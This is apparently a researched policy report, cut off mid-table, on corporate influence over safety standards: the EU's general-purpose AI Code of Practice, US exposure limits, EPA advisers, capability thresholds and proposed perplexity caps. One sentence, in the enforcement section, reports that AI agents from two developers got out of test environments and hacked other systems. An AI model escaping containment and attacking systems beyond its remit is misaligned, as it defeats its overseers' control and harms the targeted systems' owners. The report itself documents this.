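Company pressure probably weakened parts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but companies also lost several arguments about what they would have to test. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. The AI Act imposes legal duties on their providers, and the code gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, so outsiders can see what changed and sometimes why. The US consortium has published nothing comparable.

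The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Under the Act, such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and able to spread at scale. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition covers many kinds of harm but restricts their cause, both sides could quote it in the dispute that followed.

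### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024 to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised the British taskforce, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, the experts say the Commission's AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests. Companies therefore had no representatives among the writers.

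The experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. More than a thousand stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model developers were a small minority, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that the other participants heavily outweighed them.

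But the experts also held workshops for model providers alone. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that these workshops gave companies a structural advantage. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. Everyone else had to rely on large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Insiders said the minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants, despite a promise to share them.

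Civil society groups got their own workshop on 24 March 2025, after the third draft came out. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

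The investigators are campaigners and relied partly on anonymous sources, but their main factual claim is secure because the second draft lists the provider workshops as a feature of the process. This does not settle whether the workshops were improper. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

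Drafters also need to hear from people who know how a developer works. The first draft required a company to give the AI Office the same safety report that it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving staff research into risks before it began. The drafters dropped the requirement. They didn't say who had raised the point. Someone inside a developer would notice this sort of problem, but the argument also suits a company that would rather not share its internal documents.

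Companies also had a less visible route to influence through the consultants who supported the AI Office. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Microsoft gave Wavestone a partner award while the firm was working on the code, Accenture owned Intellera, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could affect what a busy drafter noticed. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Nobody has shown that the summaries favoured companies, and a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

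### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) with the second draft and the Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Issue | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every provider must assess | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; manipulation |
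| Other harms to rights and society | Provider may add them | Provider considers them when looking for further risks | Provider must look for them, and keeps those that count as systemic |
| Outside evaluation before release | Compulsory, in general terms | Compulsory if the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Compulsory unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Provider | Provider, following any AI Office guidance | Provider, with a safety margin |

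The third draft, of March 2025, removed discrimination from the list of risks that providers had to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory says that the draft moved it to a group of risks for "potential consideration", which providers had to check only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final text is somewhat stricter, because it requires providers to list possible systemic risks using examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health and child sexual abuse material.

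Suppose a provider's model ranks job applicants and marks women down. The second draft required the provider to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final text, the provider lists discrimination as a possible systemic risk, then asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older, weaker models mark women down just as often, the provider can conclude that it isn't and remove discrimination from the list. The provider cannot remove cyberattack, which is one of four compulsory risks. Even if discrimination stays on the list, the provider may judge it by looser criteria than the measurable risk levels the code requires for those four.

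The first draft said only that providers "may" identify risks beyond its six. It therefore already contained a split similar to the one campaigners blame on the second draft, which divided risks into a compulsory group and a weaker one. On some risks, such as privacy and surveillance, the second draft was slightly firmer than the first. The main loss for civil society groups was that the second draft moved discrimination to the weaker group.

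The rules on outside evaluation changed less than one might expect from the dispute over them. Under the final text, a provider can skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than an earlier "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A model clearly better at cyberattacks than its predecessors would not qualify, so the requirement still covers the releases that matter most. The requirement has two weak points. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. And a provider that searches early but finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, although it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

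After release, providers must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models similar to earlier ones. Providers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This is better access than the US and British institutes can demand by law.

The first draft, second draft and final text all let providers set their own risk acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The final text requires providers to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to justify the limits they choose. The second draft called for providers to use a common scale where possible and to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final measure on acceptance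 criteria includes neither provision, so two developers can comply while setting different limits for the same danger, though the chapter says elsewhere that it should be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance.

### Objections from both sides

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which is also a member of the US consortium, thought that the third draft misread the law. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and that one of the explanatory recitals before the Act's articles mentions harmful bias and discrimination. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to complain that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text".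 The consumer organisation BEUC accepted that the Act limited the code, but maintained in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* that the law "left ample margin" for stronger protection.

Authors objected most to the chapter on copyright. Earlier drafts required "copyright due diligence" on datasets developers obtained from others. The third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The European Writers' Council called the procedure rushed. Its secretary general said the organisers wouldn't give her a list of participants, so she had to write down names from the screen during meetings to find possible allies.

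The workshops for "providers" brought together companies that disagreed about what the code should contain. Some companies complained that it was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. After the third draft, industry bodies still objected to the provisions on copyright and transparency and to "burdensome" outside risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and was on the list for the workshops, criticised the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025) for weakening transparency, which smaller developers and researchers rely on, while keeping two categories of risk that it considered especially problematic.

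The nine experts responsible for the safety chapter defended the result in a statement published with the final text. They wrote that the work had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced "challenging legal constraints", but didn't say which constraint led to which change. They also asked the Commission to say clearly that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That request suggests they had accepted the narrow reading of the law, which makes it hard to keep discrimination on the compulsory list. They may have reached that reading through legal advice, company arguments or both.

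### How much can be traced to companies?

The drafters' notes give direct evidence that companies influenced the code's rules on outside evaluation. In the second draft, the drafters report that providers had warned of a shortage of qualified assessors and feared that compulsory testing would become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted the testing to be compulsory. The drafters responded by listing when a provider did and didn't need an outside assessor. They also let providers send their safety reports at release, rather than before the decision to release, as in the first draft. Providers had asked for these changes and got much of what they wanted, although the drafters also cited the Act in support of the first change.

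The evidence that companies influenced how the code treats discrimination is circumstantial but fairly strong. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft, in identical words, asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made that change. The drafters, quoted by CDT, said that other laws deal with such risks better. This is a reasonable argument, because EU law already prohibits many kinds of discrimination and the AI Act has separate rules for systems used in hiring. But the drafters had put discrimination on the compulsory list in both November and December 2024. Those laws and the Act's definition of systemic risk didn't change between then and March, so the law alone doesn't explain why the drafters changed their minds.

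Besides company lobbying, the Commission faced pressure from the US government in those months. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on US technology companies. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would create no "extra burden". The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code (Euronews, 2025), but that letter became public in late April and probably came too late to affect the March draft.

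Member states may also have contributed to the demotion of discrimination, since the drafters met their representatives. Google and Microsoft had sent their papers to national governments, so a government's request might have begun with a company. The AI Office also inserted a note in the second draft suggesting that official guidelines might be a better place for the list of risks. Most likely, companies pressed an argument that the Commission, under political pressure, had become more willing to accept. The drafts do not show how much each influence contributed.

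The final code did not include every change that companies requested. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to make outside evaluation optional and to take manipulation off the compulsory list. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, so nobody can measure it well in the model alone. The final text kept both requirements. The paper also objected to an emphasis on giving evaluators access to a model's inner workings, but the final text still provides for such access where appropriate. However, the paper also proposed limiting testing to languages that the provider claims to support, and the final appendix on evaluations has no language requirement at all.

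These refusals are only limited evidence against the idea that companies dictated the code, because lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get. Companies also had leverage that campaigners lacked, since a voluntary code would be worth little if no major developer signed it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. As in negotiated rulemaking, each company could walk away, and the parties whose departure would do the most damage were all on the companies' side. When Reporters Without Borders left in protest, the drafting continued.

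Providers' freedom to set their own acceptance criteria can't be traced to the workshops in the same way, because it was already in the first draft. The experts' listed sources for that draft include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised in May 2024 to set their own risk thresholds. Company practice may therefore have influenced the code before anyone sent in a comment. It may also have influenced the choice of harms. The drafters say in the second draft that, when selecting risks, they considered whether developers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. This criterion favors harms that developers already test for, even if no company lobbies for them.

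### The red lines of 2019

The EU had a similar dispute earlier over its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Many of the group's 52 members came from industry. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His proposed red lines included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state.

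In a 2019 article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger called the guidelines "ethics washing". He wrote that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that industry representatives and others then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, and he also blamed members who simply wanted a more positive document. But it is a firsthand account of influence that someone comparing published drafts could easily miss.

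An expert group had softened its advice, but elected legislators later went further than that advice in some cases. In the AI Act, they banned several uses of AI outright, including some forms of social scoring.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

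The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will be able to for older ones from August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. An August 2026 article in The Next Web reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

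These powers let the Commission check criteria that companies wrote for themselves. Under the code, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so officials can still find that a signatory's limits were too lax. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Cyberattack and loss of control are both on the compulsory list, so the companies can't argue that the code left it to them to identify these risks. Discrimination is not on the list, so in a case about it the Commission would first have to show that the risk was systemic.

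## Who decides how much risk is too much?

Experts can estimate how many people a given exposure will harm, but deciding how much harm to accept also requires a value judgement. Companies have often taken part in both, and the longest record of their involvement concerns factory air.

Since 1946 a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published threshold limit values, the concentrations of chemicals that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. Despite its name, the ACGIH is a private body with no formal ties to the US government. After Congress passed a workplace safety act in 1970, the new regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made almost all of the committee's 1968 limits legally enforceable. OSHA adopted a newer list in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down in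 1992, so most of OSHA's chemical limits still date from 1968.

### Limits that rested on a company's word

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the committee's published reasons for its 1986 limits. Unpublished company information had been important for 104 of the nearly 600 substances, and was the only evidence for 15 of those. Castleman and Ziem judged importance from the text, so another reviewer might have produced a slightly different list. When they looked for the unpublished material, they found written copies of far less than half. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who had chaired the committee, admitted that some of it had come by telephone.

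The committee had few alternatives to industry data. Before the 1970s, companies held most of the data on exposed workers, and no law required them to share it. State inspectors had little money, and university researchers relied on industry for funding and for their students' jobs. The committee asked companies for data year after year, but in 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances "pathetic".

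From 1970 the committee brought in staff from Dow Chemical and then from DuPont. Minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that these employees took the main responsibility for limits on their own employers' major products. Two of them made up half of the subcommittee on carcinogens. Both companies were contesting federal chemical standards at the time, and regulators looked to the committee's limits for guidance. In court, a manufacturer could also answer an injured worker's claim by arguing that exposures below the limit were considered safe.

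Castleman and Ziem couldn't show that the unpublished data was wrong, because most of it had disappeared. Their best evidence of bias is a single letter that Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, wrote when he retired from the committee in 1975. The limit for ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, was 100 ppm, a level that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes. Elkins believed an industry representative had proposed that limit. He added that industry members often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action. If he was right, those companies already knew that lower levels were feasible.

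### Harm or habit?

In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) traced the human studies that the committee had cited to support its limits. For each group studied, they compared the measured exposure with the limit and counted how many people had suffered the effect the committee wanted to prevent.

| Finding | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with usable data | 158 | 72 |
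| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Fit between harm and exposure relative to the limit (r²) | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Fit between the limits and the exposures in the cited studies (r²) | 0.26 | 0.61 |

r² ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Harm hardly rose as exposure passed the limits, though it should have risen clearly if they had marked a boundary between safe and harmful air. The limits matched measured exposures much more closely, typically falling within a factor of two of the average. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had largely settled for levels it thought industry could already meet.

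In 1976, for example, the committee wrote that a benzene limit of 25 ppm was low enough to prevent serious blood changes. In a study it relied on, benzene in the air averaged 18 ppm, and 6 of the 47 workers had low haemoglobin. Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's statements with the original papers for 28 substances. For 21 of them, the papers had already reported harm below the limit.

The evidence that people were harmed is stronger than the evidence about why the committee chose its numbers. Plants usually keep very poisonous chemicals at lower concentrations than mild ones, and a committee that cared only about health would also give them lower limits, so exposures and limits would rise and fall together even if nobody had considered what industry could afford. The 1986 sample also left out exposures above the limit, which brings the two sets of figures closer together. The 17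 per cent figure has weaknesses too, because the harms ranged from sore throats to nerve damage and half the groups had about ten people or fewer. But leaving out one study, of 1,182 people exposed to the explosive tetryl, raises the share affected to 27 per cent.

The committee's leaders defended the limits. Ernest Mastromatteo, its chairman in 1988, called them "health-based recommendations" and said they might fail to protect some unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger wrote that year that in more than forty years, nobody had suffered serious effects where employers kept to the limits. Neither reply fits the cited studies well, since one person in six or seven is a large share to attribute to unusual susceptibility.

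Stokinger had offered a better defence in 1968, when he argued that long industrial experience allowed "realistic" limits without large safety margins. Such margins, he thought, would lead to "wasteful over-engineering". A committee can reasonably take that view if it says so. This committee had acknowledged in the 1940s that it balanced health against cost, but by 1988 its definition of a limit mentioned only health.

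Castleman (1994), in *ACGIH*, complained that the next edition of the committee's reasons no longer cited the unpublished company information. Readers could no longer see which limits had depended on it. Companies were sometimes unhappy with the limits too. *The Threshold Limit Values Controversy* (Karmel, 2008) discusses a lawsuit that industry had brought over them.

### New advisers on air pollution

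Nobody knows what limits the ACGIH committee would have set with different members. US air pollution policy comes closer to showing the effect of changing members, because successive administrations replaced the advisers while the question they advised on stayed much the same.

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit fine particles, which can reach deep into the lungs, to a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets that level. A seven-member scientific committee advises the agency, normally with help from a larger panel of specialists. In 2010 the committee supported an annual limit between 11 and 13 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2012 EPA chose 12.

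In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran EPA under President Trump, barred holders of EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees because he said the money compromised their independence. He exempted state, tribal and local agencies, and did not similarly bar people with industry funding. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the agency's panel of about twenty specialists on particle pollution.

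Four of the seven remaining committee members worked for state or local agencies rather than companies, though the chairman, Tony Cox, was a consultant who had done work for the American Petroleum Institute. The committee mainly lacked researchers who studied particles. In April 2019 it told Wheeler this and asked him to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. He gave it a pool of consultants instead. The dismissed specialists met anyway that October, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

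| Advisers | Date | Advice on the annual limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel, meeting on its own | October 2019 | Lower it to between 8 and 10 |
| Official committee | December 2019 | Divided, with some members for keeping 12 |
| EPA's career staff | January 2020 | The evidence calls 12 into question |
| New committee, with a new panel | March 2022 | Majority for 8 to 10, minority for 10 to 11 |

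Two groups of advisers, working from much the same research, answered the same question differently within three months of each other. That is good evidence that membership changed the advice. It isn't perfect, because the dismissed specialists had a grievance against the agency, and the remaining committee was chosen by officials who wanted less regulation.

The case is weaker evidence that the advice changed the limit. Wheeler kept it at 12 in December 2020, but he might have done so whatever his advisers recommended. Michael Regan, who ran EPA under President Biden, dismissed the whole committee in 2021, appointed a new one and revived the panel. In February 2024 the agency lowered the limit to 9. By then the president, the agency's leaders and their attitude to regulation had changed, and EPA had added newer studies to its review. The advice probably mattered most as legal protection.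 EPA must explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations, so a divided committee made it easier for Wheeler to keep the limit.

The courts were firmer on the bar on grant holders than on the balance of the committees. In 2020 a federal judge in New York and the federal appeals court in Washington both ruled against the bar because EPA had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy. Neither ruling reinstated the dismissed panel. After Regan's purge, Cox and another former adviser sued, arguing that the new committees lacked industry representation. A federal judge in Washington rejected their claim in 2022.

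The second Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025. That November, EPA sided with the states and industry groups challenging the limit of 9 and asked the appeals court in Washington to strike it down. It argued that the Biden administration had cut short the full review the law requires.

### How a capability threshold works

For an AI model, the closest equivalent of an exposure limit is a capability threshold. Whoever writes one has to name a threat, choose a test for it, pick the score that counts as dangerous, and say what the developer must do when a model reaches that score.

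Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The threat was that the model might help people with basic technical training obtain a biological weapon. In one test, volunteers drafted a plan for doing so. Those with only ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in its policy at the time, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

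Biologists can improve a test like this, for instance by checking whether a plan would work, but they can't derive the cut-off from biology. A cut-off at double the unaided score would have caught Claude Opus 4, but one at triple would not have. The choice depends on how many false alarms a developer should bear to avoid one disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Governments have mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The companies were to seek input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".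 The commitments included no numerical limits or common test, and no outsider had to approve the thresholds each company chose.

The thresholds that followed are similar in outline but hard to compare. A model meets the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the model must help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Two careful testers could give the same model to the same volunteers and still disagree about whether it met either threshold.

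2021 is a good baseline for OpenAI to use. If a developer compared each new model with those already on the market, every release could seem to add little risk, and the total could keep growing without any release exceeding the threshold. But under the same framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, but the clause could still allow a safety requirement to follow what competitors already do, the pattern Roach and Rappaport suspected in factories.

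Statutes have begun to set numerical thresholds, mainly to decide which developers have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But California still requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, much as the EU's code leaves acceptance criteria to providers.

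The institutes have not set a cut-off for how much risk is acceptable. For example, they ranked Kimi K3 against other models, not against a fixed cut-off. Developers already set their own cut-offs, so an adviser who wanted a lenient one would gain little by lobbying an institute.

### A limit on perplexity

In autumn 2026 the developers began to argue about a shared limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had complained in September that common safety bars did not yet exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he proposed perplexity as a measure developers could share, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

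Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With the usual natural logarithm, perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

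OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on private code that it keeps out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One example would be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

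OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

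### The technical case

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. His evidence includes the following figures for OpenAI's models, which appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

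| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four, but it scored 12 points below o3, the most capable. A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan also warns that developers would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

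His remaining objection is that developers can shift the score by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some training changes made for innocent reasons could also alter the score.

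Larsen and colleagues, who work outside the companies at the AI Futures Project, raise another problem. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in full. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They still think a cap would be worth having if a reasonable third party adjudicates, though they consider it worse than other ways of slowing development.

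Pachocki had conceded much of this. His post listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two scientists therefore disagree more about what companies would do under a cap than about what perplexity measures. A cap could do net harm if extra reinforcement learning makes models much harder to control, but it would help, even with the gap, if the extra training mainly makes progress slower and more expensive. Neither company has published evidence that settles this.

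### Which companies each measure would hold back

A cap on loss per token would probably stop Anthropic before OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. If two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to resist a per-token cap, but Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning would hold however his company split text.

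Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion. The companies would also have to use the same test text, because some code is easier to predict than other code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could assemble that text fairly easily. The cap would then constrain whichever company had the best pretrained model. Outsiders can't tell which company that is, since the published figures come from tests on different private code. Companies behind in pretraining but good at reinforcement learning would have the most room left under the cap.

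A limit based on Anthropic's capability index would instead restrict the company with the strongest finished model, regardless of how the model was trained. It would apply to o3 before GPT-4.5. But Anthropic designed the index, so OpenAI would have as much reason to want an outside check on it as Anthropic has to want one on OpenAI's private code.

In September, Anthropic had also suggested tracking the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). A limit on AI's share of research would most affect the companies that had automated most of their research. They might be able to soften the limit by changing what they count as AI-led work, which is harder to define than a loss.

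*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies may use for capabilities research, for example at 15 per cent. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. Companies that use the largest share of their computing power for capabilities research would have to cut back the most. But a company with ten times as much computing power as a rival could still do ten times as much of this research under the same cap, so the largest companies would keep their lead.

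The EU and California laws set thresholds based on the total number of calculations used to train a model, which favours efficient developers. If one company needed twice as many calculations as a rival to train an equally capable model, it might cross California's threshold while the rival stayed below it.

All these measures depend on information that companies hold. An institute that receives only a finished model can test its abilities, but it can't work out the pretraining loss or see how much of the company's research is done by AI. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic said in September that it planned to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

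The companies may not have long to agree on a number. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would need almost three years to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

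## Which harms get tested, and which are left out?

The US and British institutes test most often for cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on AI systems themselves. They have done little on discrimination or on users' dependence on chatbots, and neither appears to have published a test of job losses or market concentration. Some of these gaps suit AI companies, but that alone doesn't show that companies caused them. The institutes also test heavily for dangers that are expensive for developers to guard against.

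### The consortium's subjects in 2024 and 2026

The US consortium began with five working groups, which NIST (2024) listed on a slide that June. Six task groups replaced them in 2026. The table roughly matches the old groups to the new ones by subject.

| Subject | 2024 working groups | 2026 task groups |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Capability evaluations; red-teaming | Draft testing standards; gaps in evaluation methods |
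| Risk assessment | Risk management for generative AI | Risk annotation |
| Security and dangerous uses | Safety and security | Chemical and biological security |
| AI-generated media | Synthetic content | None |
| Documentation | None | Templates for datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Intelligence analysis | None | Limits of generative AI |

Most of the 2026 groups work on methods that could apply to almost any harm. For example, the annotation group is helping to build a toolkit for assessing the effects of AI systems, and NIST could use the toolkit to label discriminatory answers as well as dangerous ones. Only the chemical and biological group, which NIST restarted from the earlier consortium, focuses on a particular kind of attack.

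The group on intelligence analysis is called "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", which is misleading because NIST does not list discrimination among the group's subjects. The listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack. The group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that analysts can use language models with confidence.

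Synthetic content (AI-generated media) no longer has its own group. It was a priority in November 2024, when an international network of AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on it, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's first meeting. Before it was first renamed, the US institute also called for research on the effects of using generative AI in education, counselling and caregiving, one of the needs of the field that NIST called "pressing". The consortium's original task list, in VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, included work on how people make sense of AI in different settings, but no group in 2026 has that as its main subject.

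Neither set of groups covers jobs or competition between companies. Industry held 58 per cent of the membership in both years, so its share can't explain why the subjects changed. It might help explain why both sets left out jobs and competition.

### What the institutes have published

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a broad list of harms to compare with the institutes' work. It sorts more than 1,600 risks from earlier research into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The table takes examples from each domain. "Often" means the institute returns to the harm regularly, "rarely" means it has published a few pieces of work on it, and "never" means it appears to have published no test for it.

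| MIT domain | Harm | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
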